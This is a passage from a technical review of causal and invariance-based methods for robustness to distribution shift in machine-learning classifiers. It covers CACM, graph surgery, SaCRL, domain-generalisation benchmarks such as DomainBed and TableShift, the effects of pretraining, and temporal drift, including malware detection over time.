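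λ · Σ MMD(P(φ | A=a, Y=y, E=e), P(φ | A=a′, Y=y, E=e))

where the sum runs over environments e, classes y and pairs of attribute values a and a′. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures the distance between two distributions.

In their main test, Kaur and colleagues combine two shifts. They change colour as in Colored MNIST and rotate the digits by 15 and 60 degrees in the two training environments and by 90 degrees in the test environment. Colour is a causal attribute and rotation is an independent one. The table shows test accuracy in per cent. Label noise again limits a classifier that recognises every digit correctly to 75 per cent.

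| Method | Colour only | Rotation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9 | 61.9 | 25.2 |
| IRM | 50.0 | 61.2 | 39.6 |
| IB-IRM | 49.9 | 61.4 | 49.3 |
| CACM | 70.4 | 62.4 | 54.1 |

CACM was the only one of 16 methods to do better than random guessing on the combined task, though only slightly. On photographs of toys with shifts in both lighting and camera angle, it reached 69.6 per cent, compared with 64.0 for ERM and 64.2 for the best alternative.

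Part of this advantage arises because CACM received the colour or lighting of every training image and the other methods did not. The original Waterbirds test is fairer because every method could use the backgrounds. In that test, CACM classified 84.5 per cent of the worst group correctly, compared with 78.5 per cent for the best alternative and 66.0 per cent for ERM. In all these tests, Kaur and colleagues chose the settings using data that resembled the test environment, and a developer would not have such data.

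CACM needs attribute values only during training, but someone must have recorded them. Its constraints are necessary but not sufficient, so a network can satisfy them all and still rely on a spurious attribute that nobody recorded.

### When an invariant representation is robust

Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, consider a developer who knows only which environment each case came from. Their example is a program that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. Its performance varied with room lighting, worn cameras and the use of eye drops. They call a feature invariant if it would have been the same had such spurious factors been different. A damaged blood vessel is invariant because it is there whatever the lighting.

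They assume that the environments differ only in the distribution of an unmeasured common cause of the label and the spurious factors. Three families of graph fit this assumption. Each implies a different constraint, and the benefit of an invariant representation also differs:

- **Confounded descendant.** The invariant features cause the label, and the common cause affects the label only through them. The label is then independent of the environment given φ, and the same predictor is optimal everywhere.
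- **Anti-causal.** The label causes the invariant features, so φ is independent of the environment given the label. The error rate within each class stays the same, but the overall error changes with prevalence. A classifier that misses 20 per cent of the ill and flags 10 per cent of the healthy is wrong 11 per cent of the time if one patient in ten is ill, and 15 per cent if half are.
- **Confounded outcome.** The invariant features cause the label, but the common cause also affects it directly. Upbeat people may write different reviews and also vote more reviews "helpful", and their share may differ between books and electronics. The representation is independent of the environment, but without further assumptions this guarantees nothing about accuracy, because the relation between φ and the label can change.

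Wang and Veitch show that a developer can easily choose the wrong constraint. They take Kamath and colleagues' two-bit version of Colored MNIST, in which one bit represents the digit and the other the colour, and vary the share of each class across four training environments. If the label causes both bits, IRM still relies on colour. From the outputs they report, its accuracy would be 42.5 per cent in a test environment with reversed colours. Reweighting the cases so that the classes are equally common in every environment stops IRM from relying on colour, and it then reaches the best possible accuracy of 75 per cent.

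In their second version, X1 causes the label, and the class shares vary because X1 does. Plain IRM reaches 75 per cent accuracy, while the reweighted version learns to ignore both bits. Before reweighting, the label agrees with X1 75 per cent of the time in every environment. Afterwards, it agrees 61 per cent of the time in two environments and 72 per cent in the other two, so reweighting destroys the invariance. Developers often balance classes routinely, and many who use IRM don't report it. In this setting, balancing amounts to an assumption about the direction of causation.

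Data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its inputs, does not require the developer to know which family applies. Wang and Veitch prove that training φ to be the same for every copy gives the best invariant predictor if the alterations affect only the spurious factors and cover all their possible values. Changing the brightness of a retinal photograph meets the first condition, but changing a bird's colour may not, since it could make the image show another species. The second is rarely achievable because the developer usually doesn't know all the spurious factors.

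### Removing a mechanism instead of a feature

A developer who has a full causal graph can do more than choose a constraint. A selection diagram is a causal graph with an extra square node, like those in the graphs of Butler and colleagues, pointing to each variable whose mechanism may differ between environments. A predictor is stable if its predictions do not depend on the square nodes.

*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) gives an example in which choosing features is not enough. A hospital wants to diagnose lung cancer (T) from chest pain (C) and aspirin use (A). Smoking (K), which the hospital does not record, causes lung cancer and leads doctors to prescribe aspirin because of the risk of heart disease. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Prescription policy differs between hospitals, which the causal diagram shows with a square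 node S pointing to A.

Holding A or C fixed opens the path T ← K → A ← S. Any classifier that conditions on either in the ordinary way therefore depends on the prescription policy. The only stable set of features is the empty set, which gives every patient the same probability of cancer. Subbaswamy and colleagues instead remove the unstable mechanism. The joint distribution is

P(K)·P(T|K)·P(A|K)·P(C|T,A)

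Deleting P(A|K) and summing over K leaves P(T)·P(C|T,A). Dividing this by its sum over T gives P(T|C, do(A)), the probability of cancer given the pain if someone outside the system had set aspirin use. This is called the graph surgery estimator.

Suppose half the patients smoke, and 18 per cent of smokers and 2 per cent of non-smokers have lung cancer, so 10 per cent of all patients have it. Among patients on aspirin, 60 per cent of those with cancer and 10 per cent of those without it have chest pain. For a patient who has pain despite taking aspirin, the surgery estimate of the probability of cancer is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.09), or 40 per cent, at every hospital.

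The ordinary probability depends on how doctors prescribe aspirin. At the first hospital, they give it to 80 per cent of smokers and 20 per cent of non-smokers, and the probability is 51 per cent because aspirin use is a sign of smoking. At the second, they prescribe aspirin regardless of smoking, and the probability is 40 per cent. At the third, they reverse the first hospital's policy, and the probability is 25 per cent. The surgery estimator avoids the error of using the first hospital's 51 per cent at the third, but it is less accurate than the ordinary classifier at the first.

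When some variables are unmeasured, such a distribution cannot always be calculated from the data. The algorithm therefore tries every set of the remaining features, checks with a known procedure whether the distribution can be calculated, and keeps the version that predicts best on held-out training data. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns only stable predictors and that, if it returns none, no stable predictor of this kind exists. It can also work when the mechanism of the label shifts, even though no choice of features is stable in that case. These guarantees assume that the graph is correct.

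In simulations with the true graph, the surgery estimator's error stayed nearly constant as the prescription policy changed, while least squares did better near the training environments and much worse far from them. For the Washington bicycle data, Subbaswamy and colleagues had to guess the graph. They assumed that the mechanisms for temperature, humidity and wind change with the season, and held out one season at a time in each of two years. The surgery estimator had a lower error than least squares in four of the eight cases and a higher error in the other four. It had the lowest error of all the methods in three. In its worst case, its mean squared error was 54.8, against 47.7 for least squares and 46.7 for anchor regression.

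### What a wrong graph costs

Kaur and colleagues used the toy photographs to measure how much a wrong constraint hurts performance when only the lighting shifted. The correct constraint holds both the label and the environment fixed, because the environments contain different toys.

| Held fixed when comparing lighting conditions | Test accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.7 |
| Environment | 76.2 |
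| Label | 79.7 |
| Label and environment | 85.4 |

Even the wrong constraints did better than ERM, which reached 65.5 per cent. But these figures come from well-chosen penalty weights. When Kaur and colleagues increased the weight, accuracy with only the environment held fixed fell below 40 per cent, while accuracy with the correct constraint hardly changed. When they wrongly swapped the types of lighting and camera angle in the task with two shifts, CACM's accuracy fell from 69.6 to 65.1 per cent, about the same level as ERM's.

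In medicine, a common version of this problem is whether to give a diagnostic program the patient's age or body mass index. Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, compare two graphs. In both, a disease Y and a covariate V, such as age, affect a measurement X, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG). If V also causes the disease, the developer should include it, because

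P(Y|X,V) ∝ P(X|Y,V)·P(Y|V)

and neither factor changes when the population gets older. If V and Y are associated only through an unstable common cause, P(Y|V) can change, and including V may make the program less robust. Methods that make the representation independent of V are then preferable.

Their simulations show that the wrong choice can make predictions much worse. In one simulation where V causes the disease, they trained a predictor without V on a population in which 40 per cent had V = 1. It did worse than random guessing on populations where that share exceeded 80 per cent, while the predictor with V remained optimal. With other parameters, leaving V out made almost no difference.

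The second pattern also appeared in real data. Blaas and colleagues trained a network on a public collection of 21,837 ECG recordings and raised the share of test patients over 74 from 25 to as much as 90 per cent. Adding age gave small gains for some diagnoses and none for others. They created the shift by resampling patients by age, which leaves the disease rate at each age unchanged. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about real hospitals, where that rate may also differ.

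### Where the graph comes from

The graph usually comes from knowledge of how the data were collected. Kaur and colleagues give the example of satellite images labelled by land use. The year is an independent attribute because it has no relation to the label. The region is confounded because the collectors took more images of certain land uses where access was easy. A developer can often judge one attribute this way without knowing the full graph.

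Statistical tests can answer part of the question. They can show whether an attribute is associated with the label. They can also identify the type of the associated attributes if every attribute is recorded, all the associated ones are of the same type, and the causal features have the same distribution everywhere. Kaur and colleagues find that without these conditions, the causal, confounded and selected types can be indistinguishable. Blaas and colleagues recommend using a sample from the new hospital to check whether the disease rate at each age is the same as before. But in Wang and Veitch's two-bit problem with equal class shares, both causal directions fit the data perfectly, so no test could distinguish them.

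Behnam and Wang's method, SaCRL, which they published in October 2026, tries to infer the structure during training. It considers the three families of graph that Wang and Veitch describe and measures how far the current representation violates each family's constraint. The measure is a kernel statistic that is zero when two variables are independent. If V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the three violations, constraint k receives the weight

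αₖ = exp(−βVₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−βVⱼ)

The training objective adds a penalty based on these violations to the prediction loss. As β grows during training, the penalty concentrates on the constraint with the smallest violation. The method assumes that a predictive representation can satisfy only the constraint of the true structure.

Behnam and Wang tested SaCRL on simulated data from three environments. It identified the correct family in at least 89 per cent of runs with 2,000 cases and at least 95 per cent with 5,000. For one family, accuracy with 2,000 cases fell from 89 to 71.5 per cent when there were only two environments. On data generated from published causal networks, it chose the correct family in 75 to 95 per cent of runs, but these tests included only two of the three families.

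On Colored MNIST with reversed colours in the test environment, SaCRL reached 45.2 per cent accuracy, against 27.2 for ERM and 21.3 for IRM. Even SaCRL's result is below the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss and far below the possible 75. Accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 10 points for SaCRL and 11 for ERM. Behnam and Wang chose the penalty weight by accuracy in the test environment.

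They report that SaCRL classified the problem as anti-causal in 92 per cent of runs. But the method's premise fails here, because the digit satisfies all three constraints. Colour also satisfies one of them, since red and green are about equally common in every environment, so the smallest violation can be low even if the network still uses colour. Choosing the right constraint is also not enough. CIRCE, which always imposes the anti-causal constraint, reached only 10.3 per cent in the same test.

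Behnam and Wang also used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. SaCRL selected the anti-causal family when they held out paintings or sketches and the confounded-descendant family when they held out photographs or cartoons. A statistical test rejected even the best-fitting constraint in all four cases, so they describe the selected family only as the closest of the three. SaCRL averaged 64.3 per cent accuracy and ERM 62.2 when most of the network was frozen after earlier training on other images. When they retrained the whole network and tested it on photographs, SaCRL reached 95.0 per cent and ERM 95.1.

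## Do causal methods keep more accuracy in new places and populations?

Many of the successes of causal methods so far come from tests that the methods' own developers designed, often around a shift on which ordinary training fails. Benchmarks compare many methods on the same data under the same rules. On the best-known benchmarks, causal methods have not reliably beaten empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Some researchers conclude that the assumptions behind causal methods rarely hold in practice, while others conclude that the benchmarks contain the wrong kind of shift.

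### DomainBed and the choice of settings

By 2020 there were many algorithms for making image classifiers work in unseen environments, but their developers had tested them with different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed for comparing them fairly. It has seven collections of images, each divided into environments, and it started with nine algorithms, including invariant risk minimisation (IRM). The tester trains a classifier on all but one of a collection's environments and measures its accuracy on the one left out.

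The result can depend heavily on settings such as the penalty weight λ in IRM, and a developer has no labelled data from the new environment with which to choose them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard an algorithm as incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing. DomainBed implements three such rules:

1. Hold back some cases from every training environment and choose the model that is most accurate on them.
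2. Leave out each training environment in turn, choose the settings that do best on average on the omitted one, and retrain on all of them.
3. Choose the model that is most accurate on labelled cases from the test environment.

The third rule gives optimistic results because it uses data that a developer would not have. The first rule is realistic but works against invariance. On Colored MNIST, for example, it selects networks that rely on colour.

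With careful tuning, ERM matched or beat the specialised algorithms across the seven collections. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, a benchmark study from May 2026, looks back on DomainBed after it had grown to 14 algorithms and attributes most of the gains reported before it to inconsistent evaluation. The study also describes two later benchmarks. On WILDS, which has ten real-world datasets, methods that excel on artificial tasks still lost a lot of accuracy under natural shifts. NICO++ showed that earlier datasets had covered only a narrow range of shifts.

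DomainBed compares training algorithms, but it can't show whether a classifier does better when it uses only the causes of the label, because its inputs are pixels, which don't cause the label. Testing this requires data with named features.

### Sorting the features of sixteen tasks

TableShift is a benchmark of tabular data that Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt published in 2023. Specialised methods did not systematically beat ERM there either. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), took 14 classification tasks from TableShift and two from elsewhere. They sorted the features of each task by hand, using published research and, for the intensive care tasks, the advice of a medical practitioner:

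- A feature is **causal** if it almost certainly affects the label and the reverse is hard to argue.
- It is **arguably causal** if it is causal, if it affects the label but the label may also affect it, or if it plausibly affects the label.
- It is **anti-causal** if the label almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue.

The strict causal set may leave out real causes. The arguably causal set should contain all the causes in the data but also includes some features that are not causes. The table shows four of the tasks.

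| Task | What separates the environments | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $56,000 | Region (New England held out) | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | Education (people without a high school diploma held out) | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Death in hospital | Type of insurance | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | 0 |

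For diabetes, the causal features are sex, education, marital status and whether the person has ever smoked regularly. Body weight is only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can increase it. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal, and so is health insurance, since the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get insured.

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 algorithms in tasks with one usable training environment and 23 in tasks with several. The algorithms included boosted decision trees, neural networks for tabular data, and methods designed for robustness. They tried 50 settings per algorithm and chose among them by in-domain accuracy, as in DomainBed's first rule. They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison.

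### Accuracy and the shift gap

In all 16 tasks, the models with all the features had the highest accuracy, or were within statistical error of it, both in-domain and out-of-domain. Models with the arguably causal features did at least as well as those with the strictly causal ones in every task. In seven tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the more common class for everyone.

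The size of the difference varies a lot between tasks. In the income task, out-of-domain accuracy ranged from roughly 60 to 80 per cent, and using all features gave the highest accuracy. In the unemployment task, every choice of features gave about 95 to 96 per cent, because nearly everyone in the data has the same label. The diabetes results were also within about one percentage point of each other, near 83 per cent. Even the best diabetes models had a balanced out-of-domain accuracy (the average of the accuracies within the two classes) of only about 56 per cent, and a constant prediction gets 50. The diabetes task is therefore much weaker evidence than the income task, although using all features gave the highest balanced accuracy there too.

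In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less in a new environment with all features than with only the causal ones, as measured by the shift gap (out-of-domain minus in-domain accuracy). A smaller drop might justify accepting lower accuracy, but causal features had this advantage only in predicting death in hospital. They had it there only because those models predicted survival for nearly everyone, and the accuracy of a constant prediction changes only with the share of each class.

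A small gap between accuracy before and after a shift isn't valuable in itself, because a classifier with a larger gap can still be more accurate after the shift. In the running example, if the analyser's sensitivity falls from 1 to 0.5, a classifier that weights exposure and the laboratory reading equally drops from 83 to 77 per cent accuracy at identifying patients of above-average severity. One that uses exposure alone stays at 75 per cent.

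The anti-causal features gave the most surprising result. In the five tasks that had them, models with only these features did no better in-domain than a constant prediction, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly out-of-domain. But adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved out-of-domain accuracy in all five. One possible reason is that a feature affects accuracy only when it moves a prediction across the threshold. Suppose high blood pressure raises the probability of diabetes from 10 to 25 per cent. On its own, it never changes the predicted class, but it can for a patient whose weight and age already put the probability at 40 per cent.

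Nastl and Hardt also removed anti-causal and other non-causal features one at a time to see which mattered. In the income task, accuracy in New England fell when they removed marital status, health insurance through an employer, or the year of the survey. None of these obviously affects income directly, but employer insurance indicates a certain kind of job in every region, and the year carries information about the economy. In the sepsis task, knowing which hospital a patient was in helped, probably because hospitals serve populations with different risks.

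### Invariance methods and causal discovery

Eight tasks had enough training environments for methods that look for invariance during training. On these tasks, Nastl and Hardt gave all the features to IRM, V-REx, IB-IRM, AND-Mask (which looks for patterns on which the environments agree) and CausIRL (which matches the distributions of learned features). None of these methods improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks, and their accuracy usually fell between that of the causal and the arguably causal feature sets.

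The methods may have found something like the causal features, or they may just have predicted poorly, and we cannot tell which from the accuracies alone. The comparison was also demanding because it matched each invariance method, which trains a neural network, against the best standard model from a group that included boosted trees, which often do very well on tabular data. It is therefore good evidence about what a developer should use, but weaker evidence about the effect of the invariance penalty itself.

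Algorithms that infer causes from data did not choose better features. Nastl and Hardt ran invariant causal prediction on six tasks. In four of them it rejected every set of features, and in the voting task it found no causes. For unemployment it returned two features: whether the person had worked in the previous week, which is an effect of unemployment, and the person's relationship to the head of the household, which was not classed as a cause at all in the hand sorting.

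The method's assumptions explain much of this. It requires that the variable used to divide the data into environments has no direct effect on the label. In the unemployment task that variable is education, which plausibly affects who has a job. Where the method rejected every set of features, it may have been right that no set was invariant. The income task also has over 100,000 cases in the validation data alone, enough for a test to reject a set whose relation to the label differs only trivially between regions.

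Two older algorithms, PC and FCI, infer a causal graph from conditional independences, and FCI allows for hidden variables. PC found causes in four of 14 tasks and FCI in one. Both listed high blood pressure as the cause of diabetes, but medical research supports the view that diabetes causes high blood pressure. Nastl and Hardt could run a more recent algorithm only on samples of 1,000 people, and its output gave being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

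Searching for invariance can still help identify features that experts consider causal. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) reuses Nastl and Hardt's lists of causal features to test an algorithm that builds a classifier from simple rules. The version that searches for invariance generally kept adding causal features as the classifier grew, while the ordinary version sometimes stopped adding them. This result is about identifying causes, and according to the paper, using only causes reduces predictive accuracy.

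### Could the sorting be wrong?

Nastl and Hardt knew that they had probably misclassified some features, so they dropped each causal feature in turn and, separately, added single features to the arguably causal set. In 14 tasks they also tried 500 random subsets of the features. With one exception, no subset had significantly higher out-of-domain accuracy than the full set. This makes it unlikely that one misplaced feature explains the results, though 500 subsets are a tiny fraction of the eight million possible in the income task alone.

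The exception was ASSISTments, a task in which a model predicts whether a pupil will answer a question correctly in an online learning program and is tested on new schools. Accuracy there rose when Nastl and Hardt removed the feature that records which skill a question tests, such as rounding. This feature is clearly a cause of the label, but its distribution differs greatly between schools. Even if each skill affects pupils' answers in the same way at every school, a model has little basis for predicting how pupils will do on skills that were rare in its training data.

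Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) make a more fundamental objection to the sorting of features into causal and non-causal. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, they examined three tasks in which causal features did especially badly: income, voting and public health coverage. Nastl and Hardt had published plots of how much each feature's relation to the label changed between training and test. Many of the largest changes were in causal or arguably causal features, including race and place of birth in the income task, while many non-causal features hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the sorting was wrong or hidden confounders were at work, and that the full feature set did better because it contained stable non-causal features.

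To show that the theory still holds when its conditions do, they simulated a label as

y = a·x + s·b′r + noise

where x is the causal feature and r a set of non-causal ones. They trained linear regressions with s = 1. The regression on all the features did better when s was still 1 in the test data, and the regression on x alone did better when s was −1. This illustrates the theorem about worst-case risk, but it contains no information about which value of s is closer to reality.

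The plots are also weaker evidence than they look. A mechanism can have several inputs, so one cause's relation to the label may change because another cause is distributed differently. For example, if age and pollution both cause illness, and older people in one district are more exposed to pollution, age will predict illness differently there even though the mechanism is the same. The measure of change also has no natural scale, and its value for a whole task ranges from 0.01 for childhood lead exposure to more than 40 billion for the two intensive care tasks.

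The design of the public health coverage task may explain part of the pattern. The task separates environments by disability status, and three of the eight causal features record difficulties with hearing, vision and cognition, which are among the answers used to classify people as disabled in the survey. These features therefore barely vary among people without disabilities, so a model trained only on that group can't learn their effects. This is a serious problem for a causal predictor, but it doesn't show that the mechanism changed.

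Machlanski and colleagues also criticise Nastl and Hardt for not checking whether features were stable before including them. But the plots compare training with test data, so a developer could not do the suggested check until data from the new environment were available. Before then, the developer could only compare the training environments with one another.

The two sides disagree less on the main point than they appear to. Nastl and Hardt say their results are consistent with the theory but show that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like these. They note that this would not surprise social scientists. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California, even though class size was a cause in both places. *When Shift Happens* (2025) attributes the problem to hidden confounding.

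### Benchmarks without a harmful shift

On many benchmarks, models with higher in-domain accuracy also have higher out-of-domain accuracy. Researchers call this accuracy on the line, because a plot of one accuracy against the other shows the models close to a rising line. Exploiting spurious features should raise accuracy in-domain and lower it in a new environment, so many have taken the pattern to mean that harmful spurious features are rare in practice.

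Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, think that accuracy on the line, the strong correlation between a model's accuracy in and out of distribution, reflects the choice of test data. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. A spurious association that only weakens somewhat does not meet them. An earlier paper by members of the same group used the term "spurious correlation reversal".

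The running example shows why. Suppose a hospital whose analyser has sensitivity c = 1 trains several classifiers that label a patient severe if X1 + w·X2 is above zero, where X1 is exposure, X2 is the laboratory reading and w is the weight on the reading. The table shows their accuracy in per cent at this hospital and at two new ones, one with a more sensitive analyser and one with a broken analyser that returns only noise.

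| Weight on the reading (w) | Training hospital (c = 1) | Sensitive analyser (c = 2) | Broken analyser (c = 0) | Both new hospitals pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| 0.25 | 80.4 | 84.5 | 74.1 | 79.3 |
| 0.5 | 82.5 | 87.7 | 71.8 | 79.7 |
| 1 | 83.3 | 89.4 | 66.7 | 78.0 |

The classifiers rank in the same order of accuracy as in training when the analyser is sensitive, a pattern called accuracy on the line, but the order reverses when the analyser is broken. Relying on the reading is less accurate than using exposure alone only when the shift is large, with c below 0.37 for the classifier with w = 1 and below 0.12 for the one with w = 0.25. A benchmark in which c varied between 0.5 and 2 would therefore show no benefit from causal prediction, even though the reading's mechanism shifts in every environment.

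Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets for out-of-distribution tests and found that most still show accuracy on the line. They conclude these datasets are unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious features, and they list the few that are suitable. For future benchmarks, they recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change associations abruptly. Nastl and Hardt mention promising results for causal methods on two image tasks, Terra Incognita (photographs of wild animals) and a version of PACS with a deliberately added spurious association.

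### Failures that an average conceals

Even a dataset with accuracy on the line may contain harmful shifts for some of its cases. In the last column of the table, which pools equal numbers of patients from the two new hospitals, every classifier that uses the reading is more accurate overall than the one that uses exposure alone, but less accurate for half of the patients.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed OODSelect, which takes the in-domain accuracies of many models and uses a gradient-based search to look for a subset of the test data on which models with higher in-domain accuracy do worse. It found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the standard test set.

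A search of this kind will always find some cases on which better models fail, such as mislabelled images, which an accurate model gets "wrong". The researchers report that the subsets are semantically coherent, which makes mislabelling a less likely explanation, and the largest subsets are too big for it to be a plausible cause. But OODSelect needs the labels of the test data, so it can show that models fail on an identifiable kind of case but cannot warn a developer beforehand. A failure on such a subset also does not imply that a causal method would have succeeded on it.

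### What each side has established

Nastl and Hardt have shown that a developer who discarded the non-causal features in these 16 tasks would have gained no accuracy and often lost a lot. Their critics do not dispute this, but have shown that many benchmarks could not have revealed an advantage for causal methods. That does not show that such an advantage exists. Nastl and Hardt think proponents of causal methods bear the burden of proof and should produce real datasets on which those methods succeed.

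Better benchmarks alone will not settle the question. If a dataset counts as suitable only when relying on spurious features does harm, ordinary training is at a disadvantage on every suitable dataset. Such datasets can show which method copes best with a harmful shift, but a developer also needs to know how common harmful shifts are. In the example, suppose each new hospital has either the same analyser as the training hospital or a broken one. The classifier with w = 1 then has the higher average accuracy unless more than half of the new hospitals have a broken analyser. A developer who cares mainly about the worst hospital would choose the classifier that uses exposure alone, even if broken analysers were rare. To estimate how common harmful shifts are, someone would have to collect deployment cases without selecting them by how the models performed.

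Nastl and Hardt offer an explanation for why using all the features works well. They argue that if environments differ only in the weights on different cases, the classifier with the fewest errors in one environment also has the fewest in all the others. This is true under covariate shift, where the weights depend only on the features, but it can fail under label shift, where they depend on the label, as the earlier example of the specialist clinic and the general practice shows.

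Nastl and Hardt also tested causal prediction in its most restrictive form. They did not try anchor regression or stabilised regression, which can keep useful non-causal features. However, Londschien and colleagues found mostly small gains from anchor regression at unseen hospitals.

Causal reasoning has a clearer role when a classifier is used to decide what happens to people. Nastl and Hardt point to a 1990s model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat the others at home. Patients with asthma had a low death rate in the data because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The prediction was accurate as long as that policy continued, but using it to send these patients home would have been dangerous. Testing the model on data from other hospitals with the same policy would not have exposed the problem.

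### Does pretraining explain the recent gains?

Developers of image classifiers usually adapt a network already trained on a large collection of other images. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that DomainBed's rules do not properly account for this. If the earlier collection contains images like those in the test environment, that environment is no longer unseen. This may be why ERM and the structure-learning method SaCRL both reached about 95 per cent on the photographs in PACS, since these earlier collections consist largely of photographs.

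The problem became worse when developers began to pretrain on images from across the web. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) note in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that such collections cover so many styles that they may well include the test environment. To measure the effect, they filtered a web collection into one set of only natural images and another of only renditions, such as drawings. They then trained versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, on the filtered data. They found that much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle new styles depended on having seen images in those styles during training.

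Teterwak and colleagues asked in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2025) whether higher scores on DomainBed came from better methods or better pretrained networks. They divided the test images by how closely the pretrained network already matched each image to the name of its class. Recent methods did very well on the images with a close match, but every method they tested struggled on the rest. Much of the recent progress therefore seems to come from what the network learned in pretraining.

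Knowledge from pretraining is as useful to a developer as any other. A network trained on many pictures of cows on beaches is less likely to associate cows with grass. Causal modelling prepares a classifier for new environments, while pretraining reduces how many environments are new to it. This depends on the pretraining data covering the environments where the classifier will be used, which is less likely for hospital records than for pictures of animals. In *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Salaudeen warns against assuming that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

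## Do invariance methods slow the loss of accuracy over time?

Pretraining data can cover many places, but it can't include data from next year, so even a classifier that stays at one hospital will eventually receive unfamiliar data. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that estimated flu incidence from internet searches. The program did remarkably well in 2008, but by 2013 its estimates were twice the true incidence.

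### How time differs from place

Unlike hospitals, years have a natural order, so data can follow a trend over time. A new hospital may resemble those in the training data, but a steady trend moves future data outside the range already recorded. Suppose the analyser in the running example wears out, and its sensitivity c falls from 1 by 0.1 a year. The predictor fitted in the first year, (X1 + X2)/2, has a lower mean squared error than exposure alone for the next six years and a higher one after that.

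The developer can also keep refitting the model as conditions change over time, which may not be possible when the model moves to a new place. If the hospital refits both coefficients every year and uses them the year after, its error never exceeds 1.01, and in the early years it is far below the causal predictor's error of 1. Lucas similarly conceded that economic forecasters' models worked while the parameters drifted slowly.

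A record of several years also doesn't come divided into environments. Yao and colleagues point out that two consecutive periods may follow the same distribution, so a date is not an environment in the usual sense. To apply invariance methods, they slide a window of fixed length along the record and treat each position as an environment. A three-year window on seven years of data gives five overlapping environments. The window has to be long enough to contain sufficient cases but short enough to preserve the changes that the method relies on.

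### Testing for stability without given environments

Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, keep the logic of invariant causal prediction but do not require the developer to supply environments. A set of features S counts as invariant if the same linear equation, with the same coefficients and Gaussian noise variance, holds at every time in the record. The search over sets and the guarantee are unchanged.

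An obvious shortcut is to let a program find the dates at which the data change and to treat the stretches between them as environments. Pfister and colleagues warn that such a program may look only at the label, because otherwise the method can lose its guarantee, and a change in the features may leave no trace in the label. Their own test avoids choosing the dates:

1. Fit one regression of the label on S to the whole record, and divide the residuals by their overall size.
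2. Lay a grid of dates over the record. Treat every stretch between two grid dates as a possible environment, and compare stretches that do not overlap for differences in coefficients and in noise variance.
3. Combine all the comparisons into one number, either the largest or the sum.
4. Repeat the calculation many times with simulated Gaussian noise, and reject S if the real number exceeds all but a share α of the simulated ones.

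The simulation works because the unknown coefficients and variance cancel out of the scaled residuals when S is invariant. It also accounts for the number of comparisons and their overlap.

Checking only the residuals would be faster but can miss large changes. In one example from Pfister and colleagues, the coefficient of the only feature is 1 in the first half of the record and −1 in the second. A pooled regression on the whole record gives a coefficient of about zero, so the residuals look the same in both halves. For gradual drift, they suggest fitting a smooth curve to the residuals over time. If the label depends on its own past, the developer adds earlier values of all the variables to each regression.

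Pfister and colleagues applied the method to monthly data from 1999 to 2017, looking for causes of changes in the exchange rate between the euro and the Swiss franc. Of nine candidates, the share of foreign currency in the Swiss National Bank's assets and Swiss GDP had the strongest support. They find both economically plausible. However, they had used the monthly exchange rate to adjust the GDP series, which is in euros, so this supposed cause partly contains the label.

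The main limit for a developer is that the test covers only the past. A relation may have held for 18 years because nothing disturbed it in that time. Haavelmo distinguished this kind of persistence from autonomy.

### TIF: training malware detectors on dated apps

The most detailed positive result comes from security. In *TIF*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) train detectors that classify Android apps as malicious or benign. They collected 308,637 benign and 48,707 malicious apps from 2014 to June 2025, trained only on those from 2014, and tested on the rest. They reason that malicious programs keep their purpose while their code changes. For example, two versions of an advertising program called Airpush schedule their work differently, but both need a network connection and a way to keep running in the background.

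TIF (Temporal Invariant Training Framework) treats each month of training data as an environment and trains a network in two stages. The first stage minimises the ordinary classification loss within each month, plus a contrastive loss, which places similar apps close together in the learned representation. The network learns several reference points for each class, because malware comes in many families that have little in common. The contrastive loss pulls apps towards the nearest points of their own class, spreads those points out, and keeps the centres of the two classes apart.

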